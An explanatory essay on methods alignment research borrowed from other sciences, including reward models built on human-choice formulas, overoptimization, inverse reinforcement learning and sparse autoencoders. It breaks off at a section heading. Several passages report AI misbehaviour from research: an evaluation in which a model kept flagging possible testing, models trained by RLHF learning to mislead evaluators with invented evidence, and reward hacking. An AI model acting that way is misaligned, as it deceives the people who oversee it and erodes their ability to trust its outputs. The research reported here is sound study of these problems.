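# Methods that AI alignment borrowed from other sciences: which worked and which did not

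## What does it mean to borrow a method, and how can one tell whether it worked?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Many of its methods come from older sciences, including sparse coding from neuroscience, causal mediation analysis from statistics, mechanism design from economics and formal verification from software engineering. A method that worked well on brains or markets may not work on a language model, so each one has to be tested separately.

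Researchers do not all mean the same thing by "alignment". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), the disagreement often extends to what people are trying to align, and some consider a system aligned once it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it.

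### What a trained language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token.

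The layers contain neurons, simple units named for their loose resemblance to brain cells. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and passes on a transformed version of the sum. These connection strengths are the model's weights. A large model has billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input.

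An algorithm sets a model's weights, not a person. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. During pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. During post-training, developers refine the result, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Others come from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their comparisons, and developers then train the language model to score well under the reward model. The word "reward"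 can mislead, because it is only a number used to adjust the weights.

Developers can read every number in a model and still have little idea how it works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design the training process but leave the capabilities to emerge from it. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and did it with Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Looking at one neuron at a time seldom explains much, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

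Testing behaviour from the outside can also fail to give reliable evidence. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) reports that when the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output referred to the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Methods from other fields look attractive because neuroscientists and economists have long studied systems that nobody designed, and software engineers have long had to vouch for programs too large to check by reading.

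### Mathematics, assumptions and conclusions

Someone who borrows a method can take over its mathematics, the assumptions that justified it in its original field, and the conclusions it supported there. The mathematics is easy to copy, but the conclusions depend on whether the assumptions hold in the new setting.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a good illustration. Suppose that several players earn a sum together and want to divide it. Write v(S) for what a group S could earn by itself. Now imagine the players arriving one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the group's earnings rise on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the possible orders of arrival:

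φ(i) = (1/N!) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the number of players, the sum runs over all N! orders, and S is the set of players who come before player i in each order. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the whole total that meets three conditions. Players who always contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. Anyone who finds these conditions fair therefore has to accept this division.

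Machine-learning researchers later applied the formula to models, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the sum to divide, so that each input's share would measure its importance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows algebraically what can go wrong. To illustrate with small numbers, take a model that multiplies two independent inputs, A and B, each of which averages zero. If A is 2 and B is 6, the model predicts 12. A common version of the method sets v(S) to the prediction one would expect from knowing only the inputs in S. Knowing only A or only B, one expects 0, because the unknown input averages zero. Whichever input is added second therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 6, although B is three times as large as A.

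If a third input, C, is added as an exact copy of B, the predictions do not change, but there are now six orders of arrival. A completes the product in four of them, and B and C in one each, so the shares become 8 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C. A's "importance" has risen by a third because the same information is listed twice. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness auditors of the same model could therefore report different figures for a sensitive attribute, depending on whether they count a perfectly correlated stand-in as a separate input.

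Shapley's theorem remains true, but it assumes that the players in a game are already settled, and a list of inputs doesn't settle what should count as a player. *Feature Importance* (2023) also objects that nobody has given a clear reason why importance should add up across inputs that interact. The transfer works when something like the original assumptions hold, as in a linear model with independent inputs. Kumar and colleagues show that each input's share in such a model equals its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is close to what most people mean by importance.

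Within a decade of Claude Shannon founding information theory, biologists, psychologists and economists were enthusiastically taking it up. In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) reminded them that its core was a deductive branch of mathematics. He wrote that if a human being sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact and needs testing as one. He expected some of the applications to succeed, but only through a "slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification".

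### Four questions for a borrowed method

Shannon's advice amounts to four questions to ask about any borrowed method. Do the assumptions of its original field hold in the new system? Does it find the right answer in cases where the answer is already known? Does it beat the simplest alternative on a task defined without reference to the method? Has it changed what developers do with real models?

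In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed trying neuroscientists' tools on artificial networks to find out how well the tools work. She argued that the same tool can suit a network and a brain even if the two don't work alike, even in the abstract, as long as the data have the properties the tool requires. So "a language model is not a brain" is an objection to a method from neuroscience only when someone names the assumption that fails.

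Comparing a method with a simple alternative, or baseline, guards against results that merely look good. In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, Marks urges researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, to make this comparison. The task must be one that other methods can also attempt, such as making a model more honest. Finding the circuit for a behaviour is unsuitable because, by definition, only an interpretability method can do it. A new technique for honesty should then be compared with simply instructing the model to be honest, or with training it further on the same honesty data. Marks gives saliency maps as a warning. These are pictures meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on. They looked convincing, but in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that the technique produced equally convincing pictures from networks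 with random weights. It may have been doing little more than tracing edges, although Marks has since heard that some researchers used the maps to discover labels written inside their images.

Marks accepts toy tasks, provided the comparison is fair. The question about developers sets a higher standard, which Barez, Haklay and colleagues support in a position paper. They argue that interpretability research should be judged by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside the field. However, adoption is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company can keep a mediocre method that is cheap or drop a sound one that is slow. The other three questions therefore still need answers.

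### A test with a known answer: the microprocessor

A model experiment for the question about known answers comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a computer chip as they would have analysed a brain. They used the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from the flow of instructions to the position of each transistor. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

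Neuroscientists can study what a brain region does by lesioning it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording first tried this on the simulation. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and recorded whether the simulation still reached the first frame of each game. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games, and 186 for only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of those 186 would be considered specific to Donkey Kong.

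No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors make up small circuits that any program can use, such as the ones that add binary digits. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, which plot how often a cell fires against some property of a stimulus. They counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted the count against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a neat single peak. But the circuit diagram showed that none of the five examples they displayed was directly related to pixel brightness. The curves probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

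Some of the other analyses did a little better. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, but it missed the influence in the other direction when the chip was running Pitfall. A statistical compression of all the transistors' activity correctly identified the chip's clock, but that explains little about how the chip computes.

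The measurements were sound. Disabling the right transistor does stop Donkey Kong from starting while the other games run. The mistake is to infer that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong, which assumes that each behaviour depends on a single distinct operation. Jonas and Kording acknowledge this, writing that the lesions could have been far more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. More data would not have fixed the analysis, since they already had a complete record of the chip's activity. The error was detectable only because they had the circuit diagram, and neuroscientists have no such diagram for the brain.

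Jonas and Kording note that randomness and redundancy seem to set brains sharply apart from a microprocessor, and they advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. They also observe that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study: it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves deterministically, and experimenters can manipulate all of it. Redundancy is harder to dismiss because it directly affects lesion experiments. Where other parts can take over, losing a single one will often change nothing. The experiment therefore shows that standard methods can produce convincing but false conclusions from perfect data, but it cannot show how often they do so in brains.

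Tuning curves also proved weak in artificial networks, which are a closer case than chips. Lindsay reviews several studies of how selectively single artificial neurons respond, which is what a tuning curve measures. In these studies, selectivity mattered far less to a network's performance than its standing in neuroscience would suggest, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

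Researchers can record and alter everything inside a trained network, as they can with the chip, but they have no equivalent of the chip's circuit diagram. One way round this is to build test cases with a known answer planted in them. Lindsay warns that people who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and that tidy test cases favour methods that find tidy mechanisms. She would rather use a method's explanation to predict the result of a new experiment on the network, then run the experiment.

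### Which methods have a record to judge

At least eight borrowed methods are both prominent in alignment research and the subject of published tests: models of human choice, sparse coding, causal mediation analysis, influence functions, psychological tests, mechanism design, debate (modelled on interactive proofs in computer science) and formal verification. Selecting methods this way makes it possible to compare them, but it also biases the sample. Methods that a few people tried without success and never wrote up are left out. Lindsay makes this complaint about neuroscience, where nobody sees all the analyses that failed on a given dataset, so the surviving ones may look more useful than they are. A method can also become prominent because of striking early results, which often shrink when others repeat the work. These eight cases can suggest what the successes had in common, but they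 cannot show how often borrowing succeeds in general.

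## Did models of human choice from psychology and economics capture what people want?

Most companies that build language models depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). The reward model in RLHF usually uses a formula for human choice that had been worked out in psychology, statistics and economics by the 1970s. The formula predicts fairly well which of two answers a person will pick, but it is less reliable as a training target, and researchers in those fields had seldom used it as one.

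### From judging weights to scoring answers

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that no instrument can measure, such as how heavy an object feels or how extreme an opinion sounds. People compare the items two at a time. Thurstone assumed that each item has a fixed position on a scale and that people's impressions of it vary randomly around that position. The more people agree on which of two items ranks higher, the farther apart the two items are on the scale.

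Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler version in 1952. Give each item a score r. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that about 73% of people will choose A, and if A's score is higher by 2, it predicts 88%.

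In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden interpreted the formula as describing people who choose whatever is most useful to them, when part of that usefulness is invisible to the researcher and looks random. Economists used such models to forecast, for example, how many commuters would take a new railway. In this work, researchers mostly fitted scores to choices among a few known options, and they did not search through millions of new options for the one with the highest score.

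A reward model is a language model altered to produce the score r for each answer. Training looks for the weights that make the raters' choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities for each one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

loss = − Σ log [ 1 / (1 + e^−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) ]

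Suppose the model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1. If a rater picks the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the training step widens the gap between the scores. If the rater picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and the step narrows the gap about 2.7 times as strongly. When 73 raters in 100 pick the first answer, these effects balance at a gap of almost exactly 1.

### What comparisons achieved

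People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it or write a rule for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested whether programs could learn such behaviour from human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while using it to train the robot or game-playing program. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match programs trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, and on Qbert the program never learned to beat the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of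 human time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of all kinds. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI broke the rankings into pairs to train the reward model. During reinforcement learning, it subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the language model's output probabilities drifted from those of the version trained by imitation.

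Labellers preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt in 71%. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The fairest comparison is with the model that only imitated the contractors' answers, because it also benefited from human work. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model in 73% of comparisons.

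Approval was both the training target and the main measure of success, so these figures partly show that training worked as intended. But contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72% accuracy, or 70% for labellers they had not trained on, while the labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model therefore predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

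By 2026 developers had replaced some human comparisons with automatic checks and comparisons made by language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends rewards that a program can check wherever the task allows, and learned reward models for qualities like open-ended helpfulness. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still includes a stage of training against a Bradley-Terry reward model, but uses a ready-made one and collects no new human labels. Its developers left out prompts with complicated requirements because the reward model could not reliably judge whether answers met them. *RightDiff* (2026) trained its reward model on 50,000 comparisons that another language model had synthesised. According to the web edition of Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many new projects use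 synthetic data like this instead of human data. Companies disclose little about their training, so it is hard to know how much human comparison data the largest ones still collect.

### People who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, as if all raters had the same preferences and differed only by random noise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what training finds when no set of scores fits the data. It finds the scores whose predictions come closest to how often raters actually prefer one answer to another, averaged over the pairs they compared, so the result depends on which answers they were given.

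Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The raters compare every pair equally often. Minimising the loss gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to both B and C. Without C in the data, A would have come first. B gains from winning every comparison with C, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

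*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the general result that when raters compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons an answer wins. In the example, A wins 60% on average, B 70% and C 20%. Borda voting can also reward people for misreporting their preferences, which is a mechanism design problem.

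Comparisons between answers record which one people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it gives users an average gain of 1.2 units, but the answer that includes it loses the comparison by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also showed that ordinary training does recover it if the unseen influences on people's preferences vary independently and in the same way for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because the information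 matters a lot to some users and hardly at all to others. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

Their remedy is a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The new models correctly showed much more unexplained variation in the mixed data than in either half. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of their score ranges, the best of the new models preferred the harmful answer in 13% of pairs, while accuracy on helpfulness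 fell only from 68% to 66%. When they used the same model's average scores instead, the figure was 32%, worse than the standard model's. The benefit therefore came from using the range cautiously. The test covered only the reward model's rankings, not a chatbot trained on them.

More informative data could also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal what types of rater a dataset contains, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers this way for InstructGPT, but the loss function used the rankings only as pairs.

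### Preferences that form a cycle

Even when each person's preferences are consistent, a group's may not be. For example, if equal thirds of a group rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best a reward model can do is score all three equally. If slightly more people then hold the first ranking, A gets the highest score, and a language model trained purely to maximise that score will give answer A every time.

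Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the score with a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. They then set up a game between two language models, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer. The solution is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π over π′) ]

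π and π′ are the two competing models. With three nearly equal groups, the solution gives each answer about a third of the time, and a small change in a group's size changes the solution only slightly.

The mathematics solves the problem of cycles, but the practical gain is less clear. Munos and colleagues tested their method on text summaries, with another language model as the judge. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports competitive results for a later version on language models, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to image generators. These results don't show how often real preferences form cycles, which Munos and colleagues describe as a long-standing research question. A mixture is also an odd way to serve people who disagree, since each of them gets their favourite answer only a third of the time. If the system can find out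 what a particular user wants, giving them that answer would serve them better.

### Pushing the score too far

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for many human judgements. They took one large reward model, with 6 billion weights, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models, its gold score rose at first and later fell.

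They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. Write d for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gold score R followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

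The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The best place to stop optimising is where the curve's slope is zero. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone by twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

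Random error in the reward model would not by itself explain the fall. If the score were the true value plus independent noise of the same spread, with both following bell curves, the true value would on average rise half as much as the score. So the errors must have been more damaging than this, at least among the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one used for InstructGPT, worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

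Christiano and colleagues had already seen a small example of this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Gathering new comparisons as the program changed worked much better. New comparisons can correct a reward model that no longer matches raters' judgments, but they cannot help when those judgments are wrong.

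Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions whose correct answers they knew. One language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After the question-answering model was trained against a reward model built from user votes on a popular website, people approved its answers 9 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. They accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47% before the training. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. For the programming model, approval rose by 14 points, again with almost no gain in correctness.

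The experiment used small models and hurried evaluators. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which was only a stand-in for human judgement. Still, the experiment shows a limit that better reward models cannot remove. The Bradley-Terry formula treats raters' mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over many comparisons. But a persuasive falsehood fools many raters in the same direction, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would give it a high score.

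### Inferring goals from behaviour

Another borrowed approach infers what people want from their behaviour instead of asking them to compare options. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which objectives would make a given control system optimal. Economists had a similar idea, revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed from the 1930s and which holds that a shopper's purchases show what the shopper wants. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into AI in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the reward behind it. One widely used version assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the action's value, which is Luce's rule again.

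People also make systematic mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the present. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone cannot separate such mistakes from goals. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour results from a reward, meaning what the person wants, and a planner, meaning the way the person turns wants into actions, with all their biases.
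2. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even a perfect record of it leaves both the reward and the planner to infer.
3. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. One planner, for instance, ignores the reward and always produces exactly what the person does.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. "She wants nothing and simply acts this way" takes hardly more information to specify than the behaviour itself, and neither does "she wants to do exactly what she does".
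5. A sensible account is probably more complicated, because it has to specify every human bias and how strong it is.
6. An observer who relies on behaviour and simplicity will therefore tend to favour the wrong account.

A woman who misses her train every morning may want to catch it but plan badly, or she may want to miss it and plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both the reward and the planner in this way leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description barely longer.

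The third step is a short proof. The fifth is a conjecture, which they support by pointing to the variety of human biases and to disagreement about what counts as rational. The fourth also depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that means. But even if the fourth and fifth steps are wrong, observation is not enough, because the third step already shows that some assumption has to come from outside the data.

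Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give the natural reply, which is that people routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions about how humans go wrong. A few modest assumptions might be enough for a machine to infer the rest. They cite as promising an early attempt that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. That makes the reply plausible, but it does not show which assumptions are enough for real people. RLHF makes an assumption of this kind when it treats a rater's choice as a noisy sign of the better answer. But a rater who is fooled by a confident argument will produce the same data as one who actually likes confident arguments.

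Inverse reinforcement learning is now used with language models, though for a more modest purpose than discovering human values. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned a reward from experts' written reasoning on mathematical, medical and general questions. In most settings, training on this reward beat imitating the experts, and using it to choose among a model's answers raised accuracy by up to 17 percentage points. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to tell expert answers from a model's own, using a few readable features of each answer, and turned the result into a reward. This reward improved models whether or not they had already learned by imitation. Both methods avoid the problem of the missed train by assuming that the experts' answers are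 good.

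## Does the assumption behind sparse coding hold inside language models?

Sparse coding describes each input as a combination of a few elements from a large set. Neuroscientists used it to explain cells in the visual cortex, and researchers later used it to separate the activations of language models into meaningful parts. It can find the right parts only if the activations combine just a few of them at a time. In tests so far, it has recovered common parts much better than rare ones. Since October 2026, researchers have also argued over whether neurons needed separating at all.

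### A code for natural images

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex that each respond most strongly to an edge or bar at a particular place in the visual field, with a particular angle and approximate width. Physiologists had described these preferences fairly well by the 1990s, but it was less clear why the cells had them. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for the reason in the images that eyes receive.

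They cut small patches from photographs of natural scenes and wrote each patch I as a weighted sum of basic patterns, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. An algorithm searched for the patterns φ and weights a that minimised

E = Σ over pixels (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term measures how far the sum is from the real patch. In the second, S is a function such as |a| that grows as a weight moves away from zero, so the term favours codes in which most weights are close to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm alternated between finding the best weights for each patch with the patterns held fixed and changing the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

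The algorithm received no data about cells, yet it learned small striped patterns, each with its own location, angle and width, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to most strongly. Natural scenes are full of edges, and an edge-shaped pattern can account for one almost by itself. The demand for sparsity mattered. In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most, does not produce a full set of such patterns. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined codes with more patterns than the images have dimensions, the version that AI researchers borrowed.

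The resemblance to simple cells does not prove that the cortex uses this code, since another objective might lead to similar patterns. But Olshausen and Field could at least compare their results with recordings from real cells. Researchers who apply sparse coding to a language model make the stronger claim that the patterns are the features the network uses. They have no recordings of those features to check this against.

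### When only one dictionary fits the data

The set of patterns in a sparse code is its dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out conditions under which the data determine the dictionary:

1. Every data point is an exact weighted sum of at most k entries.
2. Two different codes with at most k entries never produce the same data point. This holds if any 2k entries are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
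3. The data include enough examples of enough different combinations.

Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces all the data with at most k entries per point must then match the original, except in the order and scale of its entries.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a broader result that also lets the size of the dictionary vary. If the data are rich enough, any smaller dictionary that still fits exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries. Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which would take a second invented word, "nosidewalk".

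These theorems start from the assumption that a sparse dictionary exists. They also leave open whether a practical training method will find it.

### From neurons with several meanings to sparse autoencoders

The most famous neuron that responds to several unrelated things was in an image model and responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation for such neurons, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, but the interference stays small if few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

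The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron with several meanings is not enough to show superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons, and the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. Each neuron responds to both features, but this is not superposition because the network has no more features than neurons.

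Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied sparse coding to a small language model. They looked for more features than there were neurons because they believed that the neurons were in superposition. Their tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network that takes an activation x and tries to rebuild it:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

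ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z holds one number for each entry, or latent, in the dictionary, and the columns of the matrix W_dec are the latents' directions. There are usually many times more latents than dimensions. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants, b, to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

Olshausen and Field used the same two terms, but their algorithm searched for the best weights for every patch, while an SAE computes them in a single step. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero.

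A toy case with three features in two dimensions shows how an SAE can succeed and how it can fail. Point the features in directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the SAE uses these directions in both of its matrices, and b is zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Multiplying it by the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. These are the correct feature strengths, and the SAE rebuilds (2, 0) exactly from them. Three features can therefore share two dimensions and still be told apart, as long as only one is present at a time.

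If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the SAE gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method could detect them.

Training can also settle on the wrong directions. If the first two features always appear together with strength 1, the true code needs two latents, which add 2λ to the penalty. A single latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds the same activation and adds λ. The loss is therefore lower with one combined "sidewalktree" latent than with separate latents for the two real features.

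### Tests with planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built artificial activations that each combined about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, setting the dictionary size and the average number of active latents to the correct values. They scored the results by the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) between each true feature and the closest latent.

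In the simpler version, all features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. In the more realistic version, the most common features could appear in one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

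TopK's near-perfect score shows that the simpler data contained enough information to identify the features. The other designs failed because of their methods, and their reconstruction scores didn't reveal the failure. This doesn't contradict Hillar and Sommer's guarantee, which covers dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly, because a reconstruction score of 67% is far from exact.

The low scores on the realistic data seem less dramatic given how rare most of the features were. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The SAEs found almost only common features, so TopK may have missed most of the features but very little of the activity. That would be acceptable in a summary of what a model usually does, but it is a serious weakness for anyone looking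 for dangerous behaviour that a model shows once in 100,000 answers.

The artificial features also appeared independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues expect recovery to be harder in a real model, because features there do not appear independently.

### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

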